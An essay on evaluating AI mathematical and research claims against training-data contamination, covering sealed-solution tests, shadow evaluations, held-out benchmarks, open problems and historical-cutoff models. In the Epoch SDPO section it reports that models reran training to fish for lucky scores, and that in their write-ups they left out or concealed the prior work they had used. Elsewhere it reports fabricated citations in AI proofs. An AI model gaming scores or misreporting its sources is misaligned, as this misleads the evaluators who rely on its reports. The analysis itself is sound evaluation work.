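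This inference was reasonable given what OpenAI had told him at the time, but OpenAI's later account weakens it. Forced blowup is one of the options in the official problem statement, and OpenAI says it assigned versions C and D to particular groups. An agent told to prove version C does not need a leak to consider using a force. It would also have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers if it had searched for earlier work.

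### How similar the proofs are

OpenAI said in its announcement that its proofs and those of Alpöge and Buckmaster "differ significantly". This is easiest to accept for the Euler equations, where the pair proved blowup with a smooth force and OpenAI's agents proved it without any force. The agents' result is stronger in this respect, because a force of zero is also smooth. Agents relying on the pair's drafts would more probably have produced a forced blowup, so the unforced result is decent evidence that they worked independently.

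The reports about the Navier–Stokes proof seem to conflict. According to Scientific American's account of OpenAI's press briefing, the Euler proof used "totally different means" from the pair's, but the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. The article attributes the first judgement to Bubeck but doesn't make clear whether the second was also his. Both descriptions of the Navier–Stokes proof could be right, since two proofs can share the plan of designing a smooth force but carry it out differently.

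Lei and Ren, who had no part in either project, describe how OpenAI's proof lets the fluid's speed become infinite while its energy stays finite. The proof starts with a spinning vortex that shrinks towards a point. Each time the vortex's core becomes ten times narrower, its length falls by slightly less than a factor of ten and its speed rises by slightly more. The core's volume therefore falls about a thousandfold while the square of its speed rises about a hundredfold, so its energy falls roughly tenfold.

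The vortex satisfies the equations except for an error in a ring around its core. This error grows without limit, so it cannot serve as a smooth force. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. The pulses average to zero, but their effect through the term (u·∇)u does not, because that term multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change. With the right pulses, this average effect cancels the error. Repeated corrections then reduce the remaining error until it is smooth enough to be the force.

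OpenAI's proof does not look much like a routine extension of the infinite cascade. Lei and Ren credit OpenAI's manuscript with two ideas that they reuse in their own proof. The first is to adjust five running totals of the flow, measured outward from the axis, so that a change in one region does not disturb the flow farther out. The second is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses can cancel the error. Lei and Ren mention earlier forced singularities only briefly, among related results. However, they were explaining and simplifying the proof, not tracing its origins. They do not say whether either idea was in the pair's drafts.

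OpenAI's proof shares some features with the pair's Euler result. Both use a flow that spins around an axis and looks the same from every side, and in both the force stays smooth through the blowup. These similarities are weak evidence of copying, because the official problem requires a smooth force and spinning flows have been a standard setting at least since Thomas Hou and Guo Luo's 2013 work on a rotating cylinder.

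The evidence suggests that OpenAI's proof owes a good deal to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public work and little or nothing to Alpöge and Buckmaster's private drafts. The claim that it owes nothing to the drafts still depends on OpenAI's word. A specialist could test that claim without access to OpenAI's systems, because the company's manuscript, which runs to 166 pages according to *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), is public. If Alpöge and Buckmaster shared their dated drafts, the specialist could look for distinctive steps that appear in both the drafts and OpenAI's proof but not in the earlier literature, starting with the two ideas that Lei and Ren single out.

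## Tests built on unpublished human results

The Navier–Stokes dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody planned it as a test. An evaluator who plans ahead can find people who have solved a problem but not published the solution, give a model only the problem, and then compare the answers. If the April authors had withheld their proof until the October model had tried the theorem, nobody would have to ask whether a crawler had found the preprint.

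Keeping a solution secret is safer than relying on a cutoff date, because a solution that was never available can't be in the training data, no matter when the developer stopped collecting text. The evaluator can also consult people who know which step was hard. But the solution has to stay secret through several stages.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| People solve the problem | They work on it in a chatbot, give a talk, or publish the decisive lemma separately |
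| Evaluators try candidate problems on existing models | The developers receive the problem statements |
| A referee checks the human solution | The referee pastes it into a chatbot |
| The model attempts the problem | It finds a closely related paper, or a person helps it |
| Graders compare the answers | They favour answers that resemble the human one |
| The evaluators publish everything | Later models train on it |

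Leaking a problem's statement does less harm than leaking its solution, but a developer that noticed the problem could have its own mathematicians or a stronger model solve it, and then train on the result. This is less likely if the test takes place soon after the statement is first disclosed.

### First Proof's first round

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof with ten problems from their own research. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each problem had a human proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. The mathematicians posted encrypted copies of the answers when they released the questions, and published the answers about a week later, on 13 February. The encrypted copies prevented them from changing their answers after seeing what the models produced.

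The team had tried about 20 candidate problems on commercial models and dropped any for which a model turned up a published answer the team hadn't known about. This check caught some earlier published work, but it also sent the questions to Google and OpenAI. The team switched off training on its chats, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the team read the terms, OpenAI could keep de-identified chats for longer, and Google could keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them.

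Anyone could enter the first round with any system, and the organizers gave no official grades. In their own preliminary tests, with one attempt per question, the best public systems had struggled with many of the problems. The later submissions are harder to interpret, partly because sealing the solutions guarded against contamination but not against human help. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says that for some problems it used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work people had done.

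### The second round

In the second round, from March to June 2026, the organizers ran the tests themselves. Every system had to use models already available to the public. The organizers started each system on a fresh cloud computer, gave it the ten problems once, and allowed it 24 hours without human input. Three of the four entrants were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check the answers.

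*First Proof Second Batch* sets stricter rules for the contributors too. They could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that retained no data, and could not work for AI companies during the project. Before the test, they also had to write a statement describing what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find.

The ban on AI use relied on the contributors' word, and it may have come too late for some of them. The group behind Problem 5, for example, finished its proof in January, but the organizers did not announce the round or introduce the ban until March. There is no sign that the group used a chatbot.

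In April, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so those ten were probably harder for AI than randomly chosen research lemmas of similar length. The scores may therefore understate how useful the systems would be to a working mathematician.

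Thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
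| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has nine grades because errors in OpenAI's API stopped it from answering Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and the organizers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Momus also had technical faults.

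The referees sometimes disagreed, but none of the disagreements that the editors describe would have turned a pass into a failure. On Problem 8, they debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a claim that it presented as known, but one of the two citations for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it. On Problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT's solution between major revisions and rejection, while another called the rest of its strategy coherent and recommended major revisions. On Problem 1, one referee wanted minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution and another found it essentially flawless.

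The grading rules did not let referees rate a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. A pass therefore means that the proof is correct, but the system may still have taken the decisive idea from a published paper.

### Sealed answers and public methods

Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, which are made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. The question is how short the strip can be, compared with its width, before the paper has to pass through itself. Richard Schwartz had proved that the length must be more than √3 times the width, and published the proof in 2025. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so that a model could not simply apply the published theorem.

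Schwartz predicted in advance that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, whereas someone who didn't might need years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble the published one. The three systems that passed all followed the published proof. Their success is good evidence that they can adapt a proof to a new setting, but very little evidence about whether they could have found its central idea. The worked example at the start used 0.02 as the chance of exposure to an unpublished proof. That may be fair for Schwartz's new solution, but the chance that the systems had access to its main idea was close to 1.

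Problem 5 is much better evidence of independent work. The problem is to determine whether a certain heat equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Human mathematicians took four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved the same thing by a different route and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. Both proofs use stochastic sewing, a public technique, but in different ways. A system that had learned the sealed human proof would have had little reason to depart from it in these ways.

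The answers to Problem 3 also suggest that its human solution had not leaked. The problem concerns the chance that a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes reaches its average. The contributors said in their advance statement that their main step was noticing a link to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a nonnegative sum. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT all missed that link, although ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer that included an apparently new case. Any of the three would probably have mentioned the conjecture if it had learned the human solution.

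*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, on the three problems that no system solved. She said it was unclear whether they were harder than the rest, but that they "tended to just be further away" from earlier literature in their subject or proof ideas.

This fits the close copying on Problem 2, but not every problem. Problem 10 was one of the three failures, yet its contributors describe their argument as a version of one published in 2024 for a related kind of object. The hard part was adapting it. Problem 7 used a completely new definition, but all four systems solved it, and its contributors had found a counterexample in only a few hours. With three failures and no measure of each problem's distance from published work, it's impossible to separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.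 In later rounds, experts could rate each problem for both before anyone sees the results.

Williams also complained of an "egregious" lack of citations. The referees found missing or incorrect references in more than half of the submissions. For example, ChatGPT's solution to Problem 9 used a lemma based on the work of one of the contributors, John Lentfer, without citing it. Readers use citations to trace a method to its source, so a solution without them can look more original than it is. On Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem equivalent to the problem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. A citation in an AI proof is therefore not enough to show that a precursor exists.

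### The third round and the size of the sample

The third round tested newer models in October 2026 on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of them and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

The other three entrants did worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports four correct solutions for MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, and three for Siege, which Anthropic supplied and which ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The round introduced negative marks for wrong answers, and Siege declined to answer five problems. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

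A score out of ten is a rough estimate of how often a system would solve problems of the same kind. If a system solves a share *s* of *n* problems, a standard 95% interval for its underlying success rate (the Wilson interval) runs between

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For six out of ten, *s* is 0.6, and the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

| Round | System | Solved | 95% interval |
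|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Second | Moonshot | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Second | Momus | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Third | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Third | MerLean | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Third | Siege | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Third | Humanize | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

Ten problems are enough to distinguish ProofCouncil from Humanize, but not to show that OpenAI's model improved between rounds. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each had a 60% chance of success on every problem, their scores would still differ by two or more about half the time. The two rounds also used different problems, which may not have been equally hard. Even 24 successes on 40 problems would leave an interval from 45% to 74% for the success rate. All these intervals are calculated as if the problems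 were a random sample, but the organizers chose them to balance fields and difficulty.

Citations seem to have improved. First Proof judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Both systems, like MerLean, had web search, which could not find a sealed solution but could find a paper like Schwartz's. Access to search makes the test more like ordinary research, but less informative about what a model could work out without the literature.

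### Shadow evaluations of AI research

The same design can test research that does not end in a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and had the papers' authors grade the results. They call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the original study's question without seeing the study.

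Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles its training data. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate credits for experiments, and full web access.

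| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The original authors rejected both agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same faults.

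The papers had gone to a conference, so a reviewer could have leaked them, and an author could also have exposed them in a chatbot session. This possibility mattered less than it would have if the agents had succeeded, because a leak would normally have helped them, and they still failed.

The grading is a more serious concern. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own methods. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, who helped review the personas paper, co-wrote the evaluation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position in the debate over AI progress.

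These biases probably don't explain the rejections. The agents had AI tools review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews also raised many of the faults the human graders later found, and the scores were far from borderline. We can still learn little from the two papers about how agents would do on AI research in general, and Kirgis and colleagues present their results as early evidence.

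The agents proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the original researchers. If nothing had leaked, this shows how easily a person and a model can arrive at similar plans from the same question and the same public literature. An investigator who found such a resemblance after publication might mistake it for contamination.

### Epoch AI's training-method test

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access.

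The SDPO paper had been public since January 2026, so the solution was not strictly sealed. Epoch relied instead on the two models not having trained on the paper. Anthropic also gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5, so the dates alone don't rule out that Fable 5 trained on it.

Epoch scored each method by the share of SDPO's improvement it achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15%. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Epoch's full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts Fable 5's figure at 2%, which Owen and Bye's summary treats as no improvement.

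Both models had also repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch excluded gains from such reruns. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from existing methods, which Sol barely acknowledged in its write-up. Epoch could see the connection because it also had Sol's reasoning. An evaluator who keeps a record of a model's reasoning can sometimes identify earlier work that the final answer omits.

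While Epoch was completing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. They did better than the two older models but worse than SDPO.

Knowing the method could explain the higher scores, but a newer model could also score higher than an older one because it is more capable. To separate the two causes, an evaluator would need to test each model with and without the paper.

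| | Without SDPO | With SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | Sol 15%, Fable 5 2% | Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text |
| Newer models | No test possible, as they already knew the method | Better than the older models, but short of SDPO |

Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper's text holds the model's ability fixed. The comparison measures how much the text helps Fable 5, but a memory of the paper may help Astra by a different amount. No model matched SDPO's published result, even after memorizing the paper or receiving its text, so knowing the method was not enough to reproduce its full benefit.

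Epoch cannot fill the remaining cell by removing SDPO from what Astra was trained on, but it could give all four models a second task based on a method absent from all their training data. If Astra's lead over Sol were just as large on that task, greater ability would be enough to explain its lead on both.

The transcripts show that Astra searched the code it had received for "SDPO" and based its method on a partial reconstruction, without acknowledging this in its write-up. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorization. That reasonably explains where the idea came from, but a model can know a method and still lack the skill or persistence to make it work. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments.

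### FrontierMath and tests that evaluators reuse

Preparing ten new problems for every test takes a lot of work, so some evaluators keep a larger set private and reuse it. Epoch's FrontierMath contains several hundred mathematics problems that take specialists hours to days to solve. In their first paper, Abouzaid and colleagues reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch had all the solutions. The held-out part is the material OpenAI could not see.

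Access matters even if a developer never trains on the problems. Its staff can learn what kinds of question the test contains and write similar ones to train on. They can also try several versions of a model on the test and release the one that scores best, which favours a version that happens to suit those problems. Training on the test problems themselves would also be easy, since every FrontierMath answer is a number or formula that a program can check. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did any of this, but outsiders cannot rule it out from an overall score.

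A held-out set allows a comparison between problems that a model's developer can see and problems that the developer can't. If the model solves 60% of 200 visible problems and 50% of 50 held-out ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 25. As in the cutoff comparisons, the visible problems may be easier, and a model from a developer that has seen none of the problems can serve as the control.

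Testing a model through a company's API weakens the protection, because the company receives the problem statements, including the held-out ones. The solutions stay secret, but someone could work on the problems in the meantime, and the company's next model could in principle benefit from that work. Evaluators can reduce this risk with a contract under which the company keeps no data, or avoid it by running a model with published weights on their own computers.

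First Proof publishes its problems, human solutions, AI solutions and logs after each round. Anyone can then check the grading, but the problems are no longer suitable for testing later models in the same way. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own system, Ansatz, on the third-round problems in an offline setup, and removed the contributors' advance statements because they revealed the intended answers. Neither precaution would help if a newer model had already trained on the solutions.

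First Proof plans its next round for January 2027. The supply of suitable problems may limit how often it can repeat the test, since Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few a year.

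## Problems nobody has solved and models trained only on old text

A sealed solution protects a test only while it stays secret. An evaluator can avoid the need for secrecy by giving the model a problem that nobody has solved, or by training a model only on text written before the solution existed.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The shares below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The categories overlap, and most of the counts are calculated from the percentages.

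| | Problems | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |

The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted and produced a publishable result on about 9%. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

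The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

### How close the ingredients were

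A model cannot have recalled a published solution to a problem that is truly open. But lists of open problems sometimes include solved ones, and if 1% of the 4,000 listed problems had forgotten solutions, that would be 40 problems. A chatbot session may also contain someone's unpublished proof of a problem that the public still considers open. Both are unlikely for the most famous problems, because so many specialists would have known of a solution.

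It is harder to tell how much of each solution was already in print. The best-studied example is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from some trivial ones. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's model proved the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly x^(1/2).

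The proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", Alexander Dunn said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscript proves a new sieve, a type of counting argument, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

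The model adapted and combined published work, but anyone else who had read that work could have done the same. Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques well and had not found this proof. The number of years specialists have spent failing to solve a famous problem roughly indicates how far the published work was from a solution.

The length of the missing argument is a poor measure by comparison. The October release also included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of functions that generalize the zeta function, and they would lie far from where the Riemann hypothesis would put them. Within a month, mathematicians had used AI models to find much simpler proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Kevin Barreto's version is three pages long and uses more elementary, classical tools. Andrew Granville and others had spent decades trying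 to prove the same result without finding such a short argument from old mathematics, although Barreto had the advantage of an existing proof to simplify.

Most of the 372 problems have had far less attention. When few people have seriously tried a problem, their failure is weak evidence of how hard it was to combine the ingredients. The manuscripts don't always help, because they can be hard to follow and have incomplete citations. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point this out in *oai-math-revised* and have started a public project to improve the manuscripts.

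### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof checkers had verified every step. The hypothesis is therefore proved, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have copied a finished proof, because none existed.

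The proof is evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, but it is less informative about what Claude could have done alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account of the discovery. He began with an easier version of the setting, then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

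An earlier attempt offers a partial comparison. In August, an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed but improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. The success in November might be due to a better model, but it could also be due to Alpöge's guidance or to new literature, since OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof had been public for more than six weeks. Choosing an unsolved problem removes the finished solution as a confound, but not guidance or new literature.

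Tracing this proof's ingredients is also much harder than tracing those of the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have worked through. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean code records which earlier theorems each step uses, but not which paper, if any, suggested an idea.

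### Selection and failed attempts

A developer that tests its model on unsolved problems can still publish only its successes. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called them "a selection". The paper said each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems OpenAI had spent that much on without success. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but only 0.5% if it had tried 2,000.

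The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. But the 9% success rate also depends on how the company chose them. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A shorter or more carefully chosen list could explain that gap even if the model was the same.

Difficulty alone does not seem to have determined which problems the model solved. The 372 it solved include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to an AI-made ranking. That is 18% of the list, about twice the overall rate. OpenAI may have put more effort into the famous problems, as it did for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, where the result did not come from its standard procedure.

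The number of runs per problem matters too. A model with a 9.3% chance of solving each problem would solve about 372 of 4,000 with one run each, and a model with a 1% chance per run would solve about as many with ten runs each. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its results, so outsiders can't check how it obtained most of the others.

Researchers can report every attempt. Mathematicians testing AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by rewriting programs, reported the outcomes for all 67 problems they tried. The system improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

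Another safeguard is to fix the list of problems before testing any model. Epoch AI has done this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems that is separate from the FrontierMath questions with known answers. Mathematicians rated the significance of each problem, as Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains. A computer can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one. Automatic checking limits which problems can be included, and the pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page.

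### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This is a demanding target. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the last group, where they list no AI discoveries.

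The 1911 cutoff determines how much the model has left to discover. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces and the tensor calculus needed to describe them. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations that govern it. A 1900 cutoff would be a much harder test because the model would also have to discover special relativity.

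Disguising the problem and giving it to an existing model would be far cheaper than training a new one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried something similar with a model of 20 billion weights. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a true reinterpretation of the evidence, first with the real names and then with every name replaced. In one version of the renamed test, the researchers also removed the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

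| Episode | Real names | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |

Guessing would score 50%. Renaming worked for most of the episodes but not for relativity, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever letters it uses. The drop on the constructed controls suggests that meaningful names also give hints even when there is no famous episode to remember. A physicist could hardly state the problem of gravity without formulas that a modern model knows.

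### Language models trained on historical text

Several groups have trained models on old text since 2025, though none of these models is nearly as capable as a frontier model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with four others. The table includes their results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions where guessing would score about 25%.

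| Model | Weights | Training text | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | British, 1837–1899 | 34% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1.22 billion | London, 1800–1875 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | Before 1900 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913; 54 billion tokens | 43% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | English, to 1930; 260 billion tokens | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL, for comparison | 1.55 billion | Modern, to 2019 | 51% |
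| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | Modern, to 2025 | 77% |

They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, which economic historians built using 80 billion tokens of training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a historical model in Classical Chinese.

Some of the low scores may be due to questions that cover later science or use unfamiliar modern English. Even so, a model that gets most school science questions wrong will not derive general relativity, whatever its cutoff. The main obstacle is how little old text survives. TypewriterLM's training set has 54 billion tokens, less than 1% of the more than ten trillion that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, and the team had to train on the same text about 2.6 times.

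Very little of that text is physics. Books make up more than 99% of the corpus, and its collection of scientific papers accounts for 0.13%. The corpus is also in English, whereas Einstein wrote his early papers in German and the founding paper on tensor calculus was in French. A serious version of the 1911 test would need the scientific journals of the time in several languages, with their equations transcribed accurately. Scanning software is most likely to make mistakes in equations.

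### Text from after the cutoff

Even a small amount of later text could spoil the test. If the average book has 100,000 tokens, a corpus of 54 billion tokens holds about 540,000 books. If cataloguers had misdated one in a thousand, 540 books would be from the wrong period. A book from 1905 could also have reached the library as a 1925 reprint with a new chapter on Einstein. *Lüshi-1840* used a modern language model to sort books by date, which is practical for a large collection but adds another source of error.

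Correctly dated books also contain text added later. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits from the books they used, but acknowledge that they could not remove all the later text. TimeCapsuleLLM still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930 correctly named who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff. A library stamp would not affect the 1911 test, but an editor's footnote explaining what Einstein did next could reveal the central idea.

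To test for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each model found descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The measure is bits per byte:

BPB = −ln *P* / (ln 2 × *n*),

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the description and *n* is the description's length in bytes. The historical models found events after their cutoffs more surprising, while a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed comparatively flat. This is good evidence that the corpora contain little later history overall. It would be unlikely to reveal a single leaked footnote about gravity, for the same reason that membership tests usually miss a paper seen once.

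Later knowledge can also enter during post-training, because people or other models have usually written the examples recently. TypewriterLM's team instead took answers directly from documents written before 1913 and rejected any answer containing words that weren't in the source, apart from common function words. The team still used modern models. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, and another language model judged which examples to keep.

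This precaution would be much harder to apply in the 1911 test. Today's strongest reasoning models are trained on many problems with checkable answers. Someone would have to create a comparable set of problems from the mathematics and physics of 1911, leaving out any that only a person who knew general relativity would think to set.

### Experimenters who know the answer

Anyone who runs the 1911 test will already know the intended answer and may reveal part of it in the prompt. Asking for "a theory in which gravity is geometry" gives the model most of the idea. Even asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity gives it the question, and Shalyt and colleagues argue that finding the right question is a critical skill that AI still lacks.

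Small hints add up over a long conversation. If an experimenter nudges the model towards one of two equally plausible options 20 times, the nudges give it up to 20 bits of help, which could make success up to about a million times as likely. Publishing only the most Einstein-like of 1,000 answers is also a form of selection. It's also easy to read later physics into a vague remark about curved space.

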